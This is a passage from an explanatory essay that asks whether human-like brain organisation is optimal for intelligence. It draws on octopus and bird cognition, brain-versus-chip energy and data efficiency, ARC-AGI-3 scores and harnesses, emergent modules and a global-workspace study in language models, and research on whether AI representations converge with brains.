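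An octopus's brain can direct its arms when it has to, so the arms are not independent minds. In 2011 Tamar Gutnick and colleagues tested whether octopuses could guide a single arm by sight through a transparent maze. The route took the arm out of the water, so it could not follow the taste of the food. Most of the animals learned to do it. Octopuses therefore have executive control, but they delegate more of it to their limbs than we do.

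The behavioural evidence for octopuses is much thinner than for birds. Octopuses open jars, and some in Indonesia carry halved coconut shells and later shelter in them. In a well-known 1992 experiment, octopuses seemed to learn which of two balls to attack by watching another octopus, but researchers still dispute what it showed. Cuttlefish, their close relatives, have waited about two minutes for better food. Nobody has given octopuses a set of tests as broad as the one ravens took. Most octopus species live only a year or two, which limits what they can learn and how long anyone can study them.

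This makes it hard to interpret the octopus's unusual organisation. If octopuses matched apes across many tasks, their distributed control would show that a very different neural design can work equally well. If they are less capable, their design may be worse. It may also be the best design for a soft body with eight arms that can bend anywhere, but a poor one for an animal with joints.

### What animals cannot show

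All these animals think with neurons, so we cannot use the parallels between them to determine whether their shared organisation is best for intelligence in general or only for intelligence built from neurons. Animals also share the limits that Griffiths describes. A crow, for example, cannot copy its memories into another crow. Evolution therefore had no alternative to bundling each clever animal's abilities in one individual, and the fact that it always did so is not evidence that bundling is the most efficient design.

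Differences between animals can be more informative than similarities. If two equally capable animals differed in one of the five features, that would be evidence against a single best design, even for brains made of neurons. No known pair clearly qualifies. Crows come close to apes in ability, but the known differences between them are mostly anatomical. Octopuses differ from us in how much they centralise control, but they have not been shown to be as capable as we are.

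A defender of human organisation might object, with some force, that these animals are irrelevant because none of them has language or cumulative culture, in which each generation improves on what the last one learned. Sulphur-crested cockatoos in Sydney learned from one another how to open household bins, and the habit spread to 44 suburbs with local differences in style, but a local style isn't an improvement on earlier techniques. Crows and parrots show that ape-level cognition is possible without a neocortex, but leave open whether human-level cognition is.

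Chimpanzees have a six-layered neocortex, a prefrontal cortex and most of the rest of our brain anatomy, but they don't have language or our kind of culture. The general layout of the primate brain therefore isn't enough to produce them. Parrots and many crows can learn to make new sounds by imitation, an ability important for speech that most nonhuman primates largely lack. As far as we know, only the human lineage has developed full language, so we have no separately evolved example of the abilities that set people apart to compare with ours.

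## Does the brain's thrift with energy and data show that its organisation is best?

No other animal has full language, but language models now write fluently, so we can compare how much energy and data people and machines need for language. The brain appears to need far less of both. It runs on about 20 watts, while a single AI chip can draw 700 and a large model needs many chips. A child becomes fluent after hearing fewer than 100 million words, while developers train language models on trillions. Some people argue from this that the brain's organisation must be superior, and that anyone who wants an efficient machine should copy it.

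The brain's low use of energy and data could be explained by three things other than its organisation. Neurons may be more energy-efficient than transistors. The brain may have a better learning rule, the procedure that adjusts its connections in response to experience. And people may inherit knowledge that a machine has to learn from data. The brain's efficiency therefore doesn't, by itself, show that its organisation is best.

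### Energy per operation

The energy that a system spends on a task is

energy per task = energy per operation × operations per task.

The first factor depends mainly on the hardware. The second depends on what the system knows, how it learned and how it is organised.

Comparing brains with chips on the first factor requires an estimate of how much computation would match a brain's. Carlsmith (2020) consulted more than 30 experts on this for *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, a report for the research funder Open Philanthropy. He counts floating-point operations, each of which adds or multiplies two numbers. Estimating from what neurons and synapses appear to do gives between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ per second. He thinks 10¹⁵ per second would more likely than not be enough, given the right software. Nvidia's H100, an AI chip from 2022, performs about 10¹⁵ low-precision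 operations per second on up to 700 watts.

| Operations per second that match a brain | Brain, operations per joule | H100, operations per joule | Which is more efficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 5 × 10¹¹ | 1.4 × 10¹² | The chip, by about 3 times |
| 10¹⁵ | 5 × 10¹³ | 1.4 × 10¹² | The brain, by 35 times |
| 10¹⁷ | 5 × 10¹⁵ | 1.4 × 10¹² | The brain, by 3,500 times |

The hardware could therefore account for a very large energy advantage or for none. The middle estimate favours the brain, though newer chips do more computation per joule than the H100.

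*The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence* uses the brain's energy advantage to argue that superintelligence is highly unlikely in the foreseeable future, because it would need more energy than civilisation can supply. Frontier, the fastest supercomputer when the paper appeared, drew 21 megawatts, as much as about a million brains. But the argument depends on the limits of present-day semiconductors, and better chips could remove that obstacle even if the organisation of the software stayed the same.

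### The cost of moving information

The brain uses only slightly more power when a person is thinking hard. The neuroscientist Sharna Jamadar and her colleagues concluded that it uses only 5 per cent more energy during effortful tasks than at rest, according to Quanta Magazine's *How much energy does it take to think* (2025).

Moving information takes much more energy than processing it. In 2021 William Levy and Victoria Calvert estimated that the human cortex uses about 0.1 watts for computation and about 3.5 watts for long-distance communication. *Beyond ℓ1 sparse coding in V1* uses this 35-fold difference to argue that it is better for the brain to represent an image with a few highly active neurons than with many weakly active ones.

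Chips, too, can use far more energy moving data than computing with it. *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs* reports that adding two numbers may take 20 femtojoules (a femtojoule is a thousandth of a trillionth of a joule), while fetching them from memory can take about 64,000 times as much. We can't compare this ratio directly with Levy and Calvert's for the brain, because it concerns two single operations and theirs concerns totals for a whole cortex. But in both cases, keeping information close to where it will be used saves energy.

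*Beyond scaling* also compares the wiring of growing brains with attention in transformers. As a brain grows, the fibres between distant regions take up a disproportionate amount of room. In a transformer, every item of text can attend to every other, so doubling the length quadruples the number of comparisons. The paper suggests that designers can limit this growth much as primates have limited long-range wiring, for example by using only some parts of a model at a time.

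This is the best evidence from energy for the general-optimum hypothesis, because the limit applies to silicon as well as to neurons. It supports using specialised parts with their own nearby memory, but not keeping working memory small or putting every ability in one individual that nobody can copy.

### Brain-like designs on different chips

If the brain's organisation were energy-efficient in itself, it should stay efficient on other hardware. *AHaH Computing* describes an IBM simulation of a cortex about the size of a cat's, with a billion neurons. The simulation ran slower than a real brain, on 147,456 processors that drew roughly 2.9 megawatts. Extrapolating from this, *AHaH Computing* estimates that simulating a human-scale cortex in real time would take over 7 gigawatts, about 350 million times the power a brain uses.

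The estimate dates from 2014, and a simulation need not copy every detail of a neuron to do what a brain does. But an early upload could easily be the least efficient mind in the economy Bostrom imagines, even though it would be organised exactly like a human brain.

Much of the waste in ordinary computers comes from keeping memory apart from the processor. *Neuromorphic engineering* explains that loading a byte from another chip takes about a thousand times as much energy as an addition. Neuromorphic chips imitate the nervous system by interleaving memory with processing, and many communicate in brief spikes, as neurons do.

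In 2018 Peter Blouw and colleagues ran a small network that recognised one spoken phrase on Loihi, Intel's neuromorphic chip, and on an ordinary processor, a graphics chip and two low-power devices. Loihi used less energy per answer than any of the others, with equivalent accuracy. Since every device ran the same network, the saving came from the hardware.

Three years later Mike Davies and colleagues at Intel surveyed the results from Loihi. Conventional networks that pass information straight from input to output gained little or nothing. Networks more like the brain, with feedback, precisely timed spikes and few active units, did certain computations with orders of magnitude less energy and delay than conventional methods. A brain-like program therefore suits a brain-like chip, as we should expect if the best program depends on the machine. The tasks were narrow, so we can't conclude from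 them whether a whole mind should be organised like ours, even on Loihi.

### A person and a model write a letter

Suppose a person and a model each write a short reply to a customer, and both replies are good enough to send. The person takes ten minutes, with a brain that draws 20 watts. The model needs one prompt, which we can assume uses 0.24 watt-hours, Google's estimate for the median text prompt to its Gemini apps.

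Both the brain and the model had to be trained. Suppose the person's brain first ran for 20 years, using about 3,500 kilowatt-hours, and the person then did six such tasks an hour, 2,000 hours a year, for 40 years. Each task's share of the training energy would be 7.3 watt-hours. Suppose training the model took 50 million kilowatt-hours. This figure is only an illustration, as are the numbers of prompts it is divided among.

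| What we count | Person (watt-hours) | Model (watt-hours) |
|---|---|---|
| Only the extra energy of thinking hard | 0.17 | 0.24 |
| All the energy used during the task | 3.3 | 0.24 |
| Training too, shared among 100 billion prompts | 10.6 | 0.7 |
| Training too, shared among 1 billion prompts | 10.6 | 50.2 |

The person uses less energy than the model in the first row, but that row counts only the extra 5 per cent the brain uses during the task, and the brain can't run on that alone. In the second row, the model uses a fourteenth of the person's energy. With training included, the model still uses less if it answers more than about 4.8 billion prompts in its lifetime. If we counted the whole human body, which uses several times as much energy as the brain, the model would use less than the person in more cases.

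A more demanding prompt could reverse the result. *How much energy does AI really use?* (Peters, 2025) mentions an outside estimate that OpenAI's GPT-5 might use up to 40 watt-hours per prompt, enough to run a brain for two hours.

The 20-watt brain is not always more energy-efficient than an AI model, even if we ignore how the two are organised. Much depends on how widely the energy used to train the model is spread across its uses.

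### Is the brain near the limits of physics?

Jacob Cannell makes a bolder claim about the brain's hardware in *Brain Efficiency*, a long post on the forum LessWrong. According to Gietelink Oldenziel's summary in *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony*, the claim is that the brain is on a fundamental physical Pareto frontier of speed, energy efficiency and memory bandwidth, meaning that nothing can improve on one of these measures without getting worse on another. Gietelink Oldenziel was impressed by the analysis but could not judge whether it was correct, so he offered a $250 prize to anyone who would check it.

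By Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information at body temperature takes at least about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Neurons use far more. Cannell argues that the practical minimum is much higher than Landauer's, because a useful device has to be fast and reliable and has to send signals along wires. Critics disputed his assumptions about wires. They also replied that neurons pump thousands of ions and release thousands of molecules to pass on a single spike, which seemed unlikely to them to be the minimum. Levy and Calvert's work gives the critics some support, because it puts the efficiency of a neuron's computation about 100 million times below the theoretical best. But that theoretical best may ignore the need for speed and reliability, so the practical limit can't be determined from their figure.

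Cannell's own list of kinds of efficiency shows why the dispute matters less for organisation than for hardware. The list includes energy, space, speed and data, as well as "software efficiency", which is how well the learned algorithms suit important tasks. Software efficiency is the closest of these to cognitive architecture, and he says the post does not directly address it. If he is right about the rest, no machine can get many more operations from a joule than a brain does at the same speed, but a designer could still use those operations to run a very different mind.

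His claim would give the general-optimum hypothesis some support, because energy would then limit machines as well as neurons. But the limits Griffiths describes on lifespan and on sharing what one has learned would still apply only to people.

### Learning language from fewer words

The case from data is stronger, because the gap is larger and chips can't explain it. A child has probably heard at most 100 million words by about age 12, and a model trained on 10 trillion words has had 100,000 times as many.

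The BabyLM Challenge, an annual contest that began in 2023, tests how much a model can learn from a childlike amount of text. Its two main tracks limit models to 10 million and 100 million words (*A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax*, 2026). This year's contest keeps both limits and adds a track for English, Dutch and Chinese (Gul, Cotterell and colleagues, *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*, 2026). *Surprisal Theory is Tautological (without Rational Grounding)* (2026) points out that with so little data, a model's behaviour depends mostly on its architecture, training procedure and starting point. The paper regards this as a difficulty for linguists, but the same dependence makes the contest a useful test of design.

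The winning methods owe little to the organisation of the human brain. Alex Warstadt and colleagues reported that the best entries in 2023 used an improved transformer. Many teams tried curriculum learning, which presents easier material first, as a parent might, but it mostly did not help. The winning design in 2024 combined predicting the next word with filling in missing words. Michael Hu and colleagues also found that entries that used more computation in training tended to score higher, so extra computation can partly make up for a shortage of data.

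Imitating the conditions in which children learn has not easily improved models either. No entry in 2024 beat the organisers' own models at learning from text and images together. *Dialogue Is Not Enough to Make a Communicative BabyLM* (2025) reports that neither training on conversations nor a form of reward-based learning modelled on child development made a small model a good communicator.

None of these models has been shown to match a child's language ability when trained on as many words as a child encounters. The contests mostly test grammar and general knowledge, which are much narrower than what a twelve-year-old can do with language. Children therefore do have an advantage, but copying features of childhood has done less to reproduce it than ordinary engineering has.

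### Did evolution do the pre-training?

A common reply is that a child doesn't start from nothing. Griffiths suggests that evolution has trained people in advance. If so, it would be fair to compare a model's training with everything our ancestors went through, and the child's few million words with the brief final stage in which developers adapt a trained model to a particular job.

The obvious objection is that evolution cannot have passed on anything like a trained network, because the human genome is too small to hold one (the "genomic bottleneck"). A language model with 70 billion connection strengths, stored at 16 bits each, holds about 1.1 trillion bits, nearly 200 times the genome's capacity.

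A small genetic inheritance can still be very useful. The program that specifies a model's layers and trains it is tiny compared with the trained model. Genes could likewise specify which sounds a baby attends to, what it finds rewarding, and when each part of its brain is easiest to change. But such instructions are more a learning rule and an organisation than knowledge. The genome's small size therefore supports the case for human organisation, because the less knowledge a child inherits, the more of its advantage must come from how its brain learns and is arranged.

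The effects of the brain's layout and its learning rule are hard to separate. Doing so would require comparing a network that has the brain's layout and a machine's learning rule with one that has a machine's layout and the brain's learning rule. Neuroscientists don't yet know the brain's learning rule well enough to run that comparison.

Language may also be an unfair test. Morten Christiansen and Nick Chater argued in 2008 that languages have adapted to the human brain, because children pass on only what they can learn. If so, earlier generations of children have made language easier for a human child to learn. A child would have no such advantage with protein sequences or computer network logs, which might be the main data a machine has to process.

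### Learning an unfamiliar game

ARC-AGI-3, a set of 135 puzzle games, avoids language altogether. A player sees a coloured grid and has a few possible actions, but no instructions, and has to discover both the rules and the goal. The games assume only basic ideas, such as that objects persist and can collide. The scoring rule in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced them, rewards players who need few actions. For each level,

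S = (h/a)², up to a maximum of 115 per cent,

where a is the number of actions the AI system takes and h is the number taken by the median person who completed the level. If h is 10, a system that takes 20 actions scores 25 per cent and one that takes 100 scores 1 per cent. Later levels count for more. In a game of five levels, a system that matches the median person on the first three and fails the other two scores (1 + 2 + 3)/15 = 40 per cent.

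The paper says that humans can solve all the games, meaning that at least two people solved each one on a first attempt. But individuals often fail. *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, published by ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, reports that people succeeded in 145 of 342 attempts at the 25 public games, or 42 per cent.

When ARC-AGI-3 launched in March 2026, the best AI system, Anthropic's Opus 4.6, scored 0.50 per cent under the revised scoring. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the foundation's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the game. Astra scored 99.9 per cent with a harness that used OpenAI's own methods of managing the model's memory. With the second harness and the most reasoning, it needed fewer actions than the median person on 96 per cent of levels, and 51.7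 per cent fewer on average. ARC Prize had expected people to keep needing fewer actions than machines.

This seriously weakens the claim that learning from little experience requires human-like organisation. OpenAI can copy Astra at any time, so at least one of the five features is unnecessary for learning new games quickly. But the score counts only actions, not how long a system thinks or how much it learned beforehand, and practice on similar puzzles can replace learning on the spot. According to the paper, this may have happened with earlier versions of the test, because Google's Gemini 3 used their numbering of the colours although its prompt had not mentioned it. The private games differ from the public ones to make such practice less useful. People also start with a lifetime of practice at handling objects, and many have played video games.

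Taking few actions doesn't imply that a system uses human methods either. Astra kept its notes in a terse algebraic shorthand of its own, recording where objects were and what to do next. *Beyond Answers, Traces, and Efficiency* (2026) argues that researchers should not define good reasoning as human-like efficiency.

Astra was economical with actions, but it also cost far more than human players and probably used far more energy. The 99.9 per cent run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 each. ARC Prize paid its human players about $12.78 per game attempted, plus $5 for each success. At the public games' success rate, that is about $35 per game solved, though probably more for the harder private games. ARC Prize doesn't report Astra's energy use, but if only 1 per cent of the cost was for electricity at 20 cents per kilowatt-hour, Astra used 17 kilowatt-hours per game, over 2,000 times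 as much as a human brain uses per game solved.

### What the two harnesses reveal about memory

Both of Astra's scores come from the same model, so the gap between them isn't due to a difference in hardware or amount of training.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Harness with OpenAI's memory management |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
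| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Very high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 34 points higher with OpenAI's memory management and no reasoning than with the standard harness and maximum reasoning. On the games Astra solved both ways, OpenAI's method used 49 per cent fewer tokens.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains the likely reason, using an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, kept only its moves and brief notes, and dropped the oldest part of this record when it grew too long. OpenAI instead let the model keep its reasoning from one move to the next, and replaced the record with a summary when it grew too long. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3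 to 38.3 per cent, while it produced a sixth as much output.

A person under the original conditions would forget every thought after each move and have to reconstruct the game from notes. Critics quoted in Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* object that Astra's top score depended on OpenAI's own software. That is a good reason to use the standard harness to compare different companies' models. But OpenAI's software seems fairer for comparing a model with people, who could remember their earlier thoughts.

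A better memory improved performance across the whole set of games, but advice about particular games helped only where it applied. Researchers at Duke University built a harness with a strategy for a few of the public games. It raised Opus 4.6's score from 0 to 97.1 per cent on a variant of one game and left it at 0 on another.

So the organisation of memory can matter more than additional thinking, which gives some support to separate memory systems, the third feature of human-like organisation. The support is limited because the model was helped by keeping recent reasoning and summarising the rest, which a machine can do in a single running record, without separate stores for facts and skills. OpenAI also trains its models to work with their past reasoning available, so some of the gain may come from testing Astra under the conditions it was trained for. To find out how much, researchers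 would have to train two models, one with each kind of memory, on the same data and with the same computation, and test both on games that neither had seen.

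## Do artificial networks become human-like by themselves?

OpenAI's engineers designed the memory management that raised the score of their model GPT-6 Astra on the ARC-AGI-3 games. Features that emerge in training without anyone designing them are better evidence about which designs suit machines, because they do not simply reflect an engineer's idea. Researchers have reported several such features, including specialised parts for different kinds of thinking and something like the narrow channel of deliberate human thought.

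A network can resemble a brain in its representations or in its organisation. Their representations are similar if both treat the same things as alike, for example by responding to a photograph of a wolf much as they respond to one of a dog. Their organisation is similar if both divide up their work in the same way. A network could have representations similar to a brain's and still divide up its work quite differently. The general-optimum hypothesis is about organisation, so similar representations support it only indirectly.

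### Specialised parts that nobody designed

In 2019 Guangyu Robert Yang and colleagues trained simple recurrent networks on 20 cognitive tasks. According to *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026), the networks developed groups of units that were each active during only one task. The networks could instead have used all their units for every task.

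People recognise faces and objects with different patches of the brain. In 2022 Katharina Dobs and colleagues investigated whether this is an accident of evolution or a good way to build a visual system. They trained two networks with the same layout, one on faces and the other on objects. *A tale of two lexica* reports that each network did worse on the other's task than the network trained for it, so features that suit faces don't suit objects. When Dobs and colleagues trained a single network on both tasks, it separated into two subnetworks, one for each task, without the penalty on connections that Clune and colleagues had used to produce modules.

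Such a network can even share the common human mistake of seeing faces in clouds or electrical sockets, which psychologists call pareidolia. In *Human-like face pareidolia emerges in deep neural networks*, Gupta and Dobs (2025) trained networks on various combinations of face and object tasks, and found human-like pareidolia in those trained to recognise both. This shared error is informative because training did not reward it.

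However, a unit that responds mainly to faces does not prove that training produced a face module. *Emergence of Emotion Selectivity in Deep Neural Networks* describes experiments that found such units in untrained networks with random connections, along with units that respond to particular numbers of items. *Face detection in untrained deep neural networks* (2021) suggests that some of the brain's innate abilities could begin this way. A large random network is likely to contain a few units that happen to favour faces. Researchers therefore need to disable the units and see what the network can no longer do.

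### Language and reasoning in language models

*The LLM Language Network* (AlKhamissi, Tuckute et al., 2025) tested language models with the method neuroscientists use to find the brain's language areas. The study gave each model 240 sentences and 240 strings of invented words, then selected the units whose response to the sentences most exceeded their response to the strings. These units responded less to scrambled real words or to grammatical sentences made of invented words, and least to scrambled invented words. The brain's language areas show the same pattern.

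The researchers then disabled these units in ten models. Disabling the 0.125 per cent of units most selective for language had a large effect on language tests (0.8 standard deviations), while disabling the same number of random units had a small effect (0.1). When the most selective 1 per cent of its units were disabled, a model called Falcon-7B continued "The quick brown fox" with "SomeSReadWhenISearchSome", whereas with random units disabled it still wrote "jumps over the lazy dog".

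The method worked less well for other abilities. It found units specialised for reasoning in only three of the ten models, and units specialised for understanding other people in only four. The brain, by contrast, has a separate network of areas for each of these abilities.

Han and colleagues found a much closer match in 2026, with larger models and a different method. They tested six models, with between 24 billion and 123 billion connection strengths, on 46 tasks. The tasks covered language, formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and computer code), physical reasoning and social reasoning, each of which depends on a different network in the human brain. Every problem came with a slightly altered version that had a different answer, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. They gave each neuron a score:

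score = (activity on the original − activity on the altered version) × effect of the neuron on the answer.

Suppose a neuron's activity is 3 on the original problem and 1 on the altered one, and each extra unit of activity raises the model's preference for "101" over "102" by 0.2. Its score is (3 − 1) × 0.2 = 0.4. A neuron whose activity changes but has no effect on the answer scores zero.

For each task, Han and colleagues selected the 0.1 per cent of neurons with the highest scores. Two tasks shared 12.9 per cent of these neurons on average if they were in the same domain, and 3.0 per cent if they were not. A program that sorted the tasks by overlap alone came close to recovering all four domains. The researchers then replaced the activity of one task's neurons with the activity those neurons had on the altered problems, and measured how much accuracy fell on the other tasks.

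| Neurons disrupted | Fall in accuracy, same domain | Fall in accuracy, other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4% | Under 0.5% |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0% | 3.0% |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0% | 4.1% |
| Social reasoning | 7.9% | 2.0% |

Problems about people use different words from problems about objects, so Han and colleagues checked whether the groups merely reflect vocabulary. They used GPT-2, a much weaker model from 2019 that represents what the words mean but cannot do the reasoning tasks. GPT-2 separated language from everything else, but did not separate the three kinds of reasoning from one another. The finer division therefore seems to come with the ability to reason. This may also be why the 2025 experiments on smaller models found so little of this division, though the change of method could be the reason instead.

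The modules are looser than the word "module" suggests. Even within a domain, two tasks shared only about an eighth of their most important neurons. Tasks in different domains still shared about 30 times as many as they would if the neurons were chosen at random. Many of these tasks have also never been studied with brain scans, so Han and colleagues had to assign some of them to brain networks by judgement.

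Their finding nevertheless weakens one argument for the neuron-only hypothesis. A brain saves energy by using only a small, specialised group of neurons for each task. Training doesn't penalise a language model for having many active neurons, yet specialised groups appeared anyway. Han and colleagues suggest that they form because they reduce interference between skills. If the same neurons handled arithmetic and social reasoning, improving one skill could damage the other, and using both at once could mix them up. Such interference could occur in any network that learns many skills.

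### A workspace in Claude

Specialised parts have to share information. The psychologist Bernard Baars proposed global workspace theory in 1988 to explain how the brain does this. The brain contains many processors, for functions such as vision, language and movement, which work in parallel and outside awareness. At any moment, a small amount of information enters a shared workspace, which broadcasts it to all the processors. A person can then talk about the information, remember it or reason with it. According to the theory, being conscious of something in this functional sense simply means that it has entered the workspace.

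Stanislas Dehaene, Jean-Pierre Changeux and Lionel Naccache developed a version of the theory based on neurons with long-range connections. *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (Dehaene and Naccache, 2026) describes two signs of such a workspace. One is ignition, in which activity either spreads suddenly across much of the brain or dies away about a quarter of a second after a stimulus. The other is limited capacity, which explains why someone concentrating on one thing can miss another in plain sight. The theory is thus an account of the narrow serial channel, one of the five features of human-like organisation.

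In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, reported a similar arrangement in Claude, a family of language models made by Anthropic, where they work. A language model passes text through a series of layers, each of which updates a long list of numbers for every word or piece of a word. The researchers looked for patterns in these numbers that correspond to something the model could put into words. Their tool, the Jacobian lens, calculates

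J = average of ∂(final layer) / ∂(middle layer).

The derivative measures how much the final layer's numbers change, at the same point in the text or later, when the middle layer's numbers change slightly. Averaging it over a thousand texts shows what a pattern generally disposes the model to say, rather than its effect in one passage. Applying J to the model's activity, and then the model's usual last step, gives a ranked list of words. The researchers call the patterns that the lens detects the J-space.

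They asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. Just before it answered, the lens showed the pattern for "soccer". When they replaced this with the pattern for "rugby", the model answered "Rugby". This result could be trivial, since the lens looks for patterns that affect the model's words. So they split the representations of various concepts into a part inside the J-space and a part outside it, and repeated the swap with each part at equal strength. Swapping the part inside put the new answer among the model's five most likely outputs in 59 per cent of trials, compared with 5 per cent for the part outside, even though the part inside accounted for only 6 or 7 per cent of the variation.

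The J-space also contains steps of calculations that the model never writes down. When told to evaluate 3² − 2 while copying a sentence about a painting, the model wrote only the sentence, but the lens showed "nine" and then, in later layers, "seven". In another test, the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space while the model read a Spanish passage. The model then named the language as French and gave the old currency as the franc, but continued writing in Spanish. It apparently relies on the J-space to answer questions about the language but not to write in it. When the researchers suppressed most of the J-space, the model remained fluent but became worse at multi-step reasoning.

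| Feature | The brain, according to the theory | Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Selectivity | Most processing stays outside the workspace | Similar: the J-space accounts for at most 10% of variation in activity |
| Broadcasting | Many processors read the contents | Similar, but in a single pass through the layers |
| Capacity | Usually three or four items | About 25 words, or roughly six ideas |
| All-or-none entry | Information ignites the workspace or fades | Partly: later layers settle on one reading of ambiguous evidence |
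| Separate input processors | Vision, language and so on | Not clearly present |
| Dedicated neurons | Cells with long-range connections | Absent: the same units carry other information |
| Self-sustaining activity | Loops between regions keep a thought active | Largely absent |

Dehaene and Naccache call the finding a landmark, though they developed the theory and have an interest in its success. They want a stricter test of ignition that would show a model images of gradually increasing contrast and check whether the J-space switches on abruptly. They also doubt that the model has a bottleneck as severe as ours. Holding a concept in mind made it only moderately worse at arithmetic. Hugging Face's *J-Space*, an independent explanation of the method, reproduces a small example on an open model. This is some evidence that the lens works outside Anthropic, but repeating the swaps and suppressions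 would be much stronger evidence.

The result matters here because the J-space arose without the constraints of slow neurons or limited skull space. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that a shared format is useful because one part of the network can write a result once and many others can read it. If the J-space arose for that reason, other machines may develop workspaces too. But it could also have arisen because a language model has to produce one word at a time, much as people are suggested to think serially because early animals had only one body to steer. If so, a machine with a thousand outputs might not need a single workspace.

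### Do all good networks learn the same picture of the world?

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that as networks become larger and more capable, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even if some networks learn from pictures and others from text. The name refers to Plato's allegory of prisoners who see only the shadows of real things. Pictures and sentences are like different shadows of the same objects, so a network that learns enough from either should come to represent the objects themselves.

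*Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) explains that Huh and colleagues tested this by checking whether items that are close together in one network are also close together in another. For example, an image network might place a photograph of a dog nearest to photographs of a wolf, a fox and a cat. A language model might place the dog's caption nearest to the captions for the wolf, the cat and a horse. The two lists share two of three neighbours, so the dog's score is 0.67. Averaging the scores of many items gives a score for the pair of networks.

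Critics have challenged both the measurements and their interpretation. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger and colleagues, 2026) raises a problem with the measurements. As *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) explains it, some of the apparent convergence may be coincidental, because larger networks offer more chances for a match. Suppose a researcher compares every layer of one network with every layer of another and reports the best match. Two 12-layer networks give 144 comparisons, and two 48-layer networks give 2,304. The best score could rise with size even if the networks were no more alike.

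*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that networks develop similar representations but rejects the Platonic explanation. Reality is not itself a representation, so representations cannot converge on it. Bosch and colleagues avoid this problem by attributing the similarity to shared limits, goals and surroundings.

Comparing networks with brains is one way to test the Platonic hypothesis. If brains share the ideal representation, whatever brings networks closer to it should also make them more like brains. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* derives this prediction, which implies that the resemblance should grow as networks improve.

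### Better networks, poorer matches

For some years, vision networks seemed to become human-like by themselves. In 2013 Daniel Yamins and colleagues found that units in a network trained to recognise objects responded to images much as neurons do in the monkey's inferotemporal cortex, a late stage of visual processing. More accurate networks generally predicted those neurons' responses better. But *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models* (Linsley, Rodriguez Rodriguez et al., 2023) reported that this trend had reversed, with more accurate networks now predicting the responses less well.

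Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025), in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, found the same reversal in three sets of data. On ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, networks matched the monkey neurons better as their accuracy rose to about 70 per cent, where they explained roughly half the variation in the neurons' responses. Networks more accurate than that matched the neurons less well. Of the hundreds of networks in one comparison, 111 were as accurate as people and four were more accurate. One of those four, EVA-02 from 2023, predicted the neurons' responses no better than MobileNetV3 from 2019.

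To find out why, the researchers had people play a game in which they marked the parts of a picture that helped to identify an object, then compared these marks with the parts that most affected each network's decision. The network that matched people best shared about half the variation in their marks and was only moderately accurate. More accurate networks relied increasingly on other clues, such as backgrounds, textures and watermarks. Training networks to use the parts that people had marked made them better at predicting the responses of the monkey neurons. The networks could therefore use more human-like methods, but training on labelled photographs had not led them to.

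That the resemblance shrinks as performance improves counts against a human-like design being a general optimum, at least in vision. But the more accurate networks may be better at ImageNet without being better at vision in general. A network that recognises a fish by the angler's hands, for example, has learned a fact about photographs that might be useless to a robot in a river. The finding also concerns which visual features a network uses, and a network could use features that humans don't while still dividing up its work as a brain does.

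Language models show a plateau instead of a clear reversal. *From Language to Cognition* (AlKhamissi, Tuckute et al., 2025) examined eight Pythia models of different sizes at 34 points during training. The study used each model's activity to predict the brain activity of people who had read or heard the same text. The match improved sharply until the models had seen about 8 billion tokens, then levelled off for the rest of the 300 billion. Larger models did not reliably match better than smaller ones. Even untrained models scored about half as high as trained ones, mainly because their design combines information from several words, so part of the resemblance comes from an engineering choice.

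The models' match to the brain rose with their knowledge of grammar and stopped rising once they had mastered it, while their reasoning and knowledge of the world kept improving. The models were not necessarily becoming less human-like overall, because the researchers looked only at the brain's language areas, which do little reasoning. People reason with other areas, and Han and colleagues' much larger models also separate reasoning from language.

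The models diverged from people more clearly in their behaviour. Early in training, the words that a model predicted poorly tended to be those on which human readers slowed down. This relationship weakened as the models became better than people at predicting words. They could use statistical patterns that a human reader would not notice. A model that stopped improving when it matched people would be more human-like but worse at prediction.

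### How much did the networks learn from us?

Human-made data could account for much of the resemblance in language models. Han and colleagues' models learned from text by people whose brains process social, physical and formal reasoning separately. The GPT-2 comparison shows that vocabulary alone doesn't produce the divisions, but a capable model might still learn them by imitating how people reason. The J-space could also come from human-made data. People can write down only thoughts they are able to report, so keeping track of what it might output would help a model predict their writing. A workspace in a network that had never seen human language would be much more surprising.

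The image networks learned from photographs that people chose and labelled. This is less of a problem for Yang and colleagues' small networks, which didn't learn from human writing or pictures. But researchers had already divided the work into separate tasks. Finding a separate group of units for each task would be stronger evidence if the networks had had to learn those divisions themselves.

AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, comes closer to an independent case because it learned chess by playing against itself, without human games or advice. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) describes a method for extracting concepts from AlphaZero that were new to human players. Four top grandmasters performed better on positions illustrating these concepts after they were shown examples.

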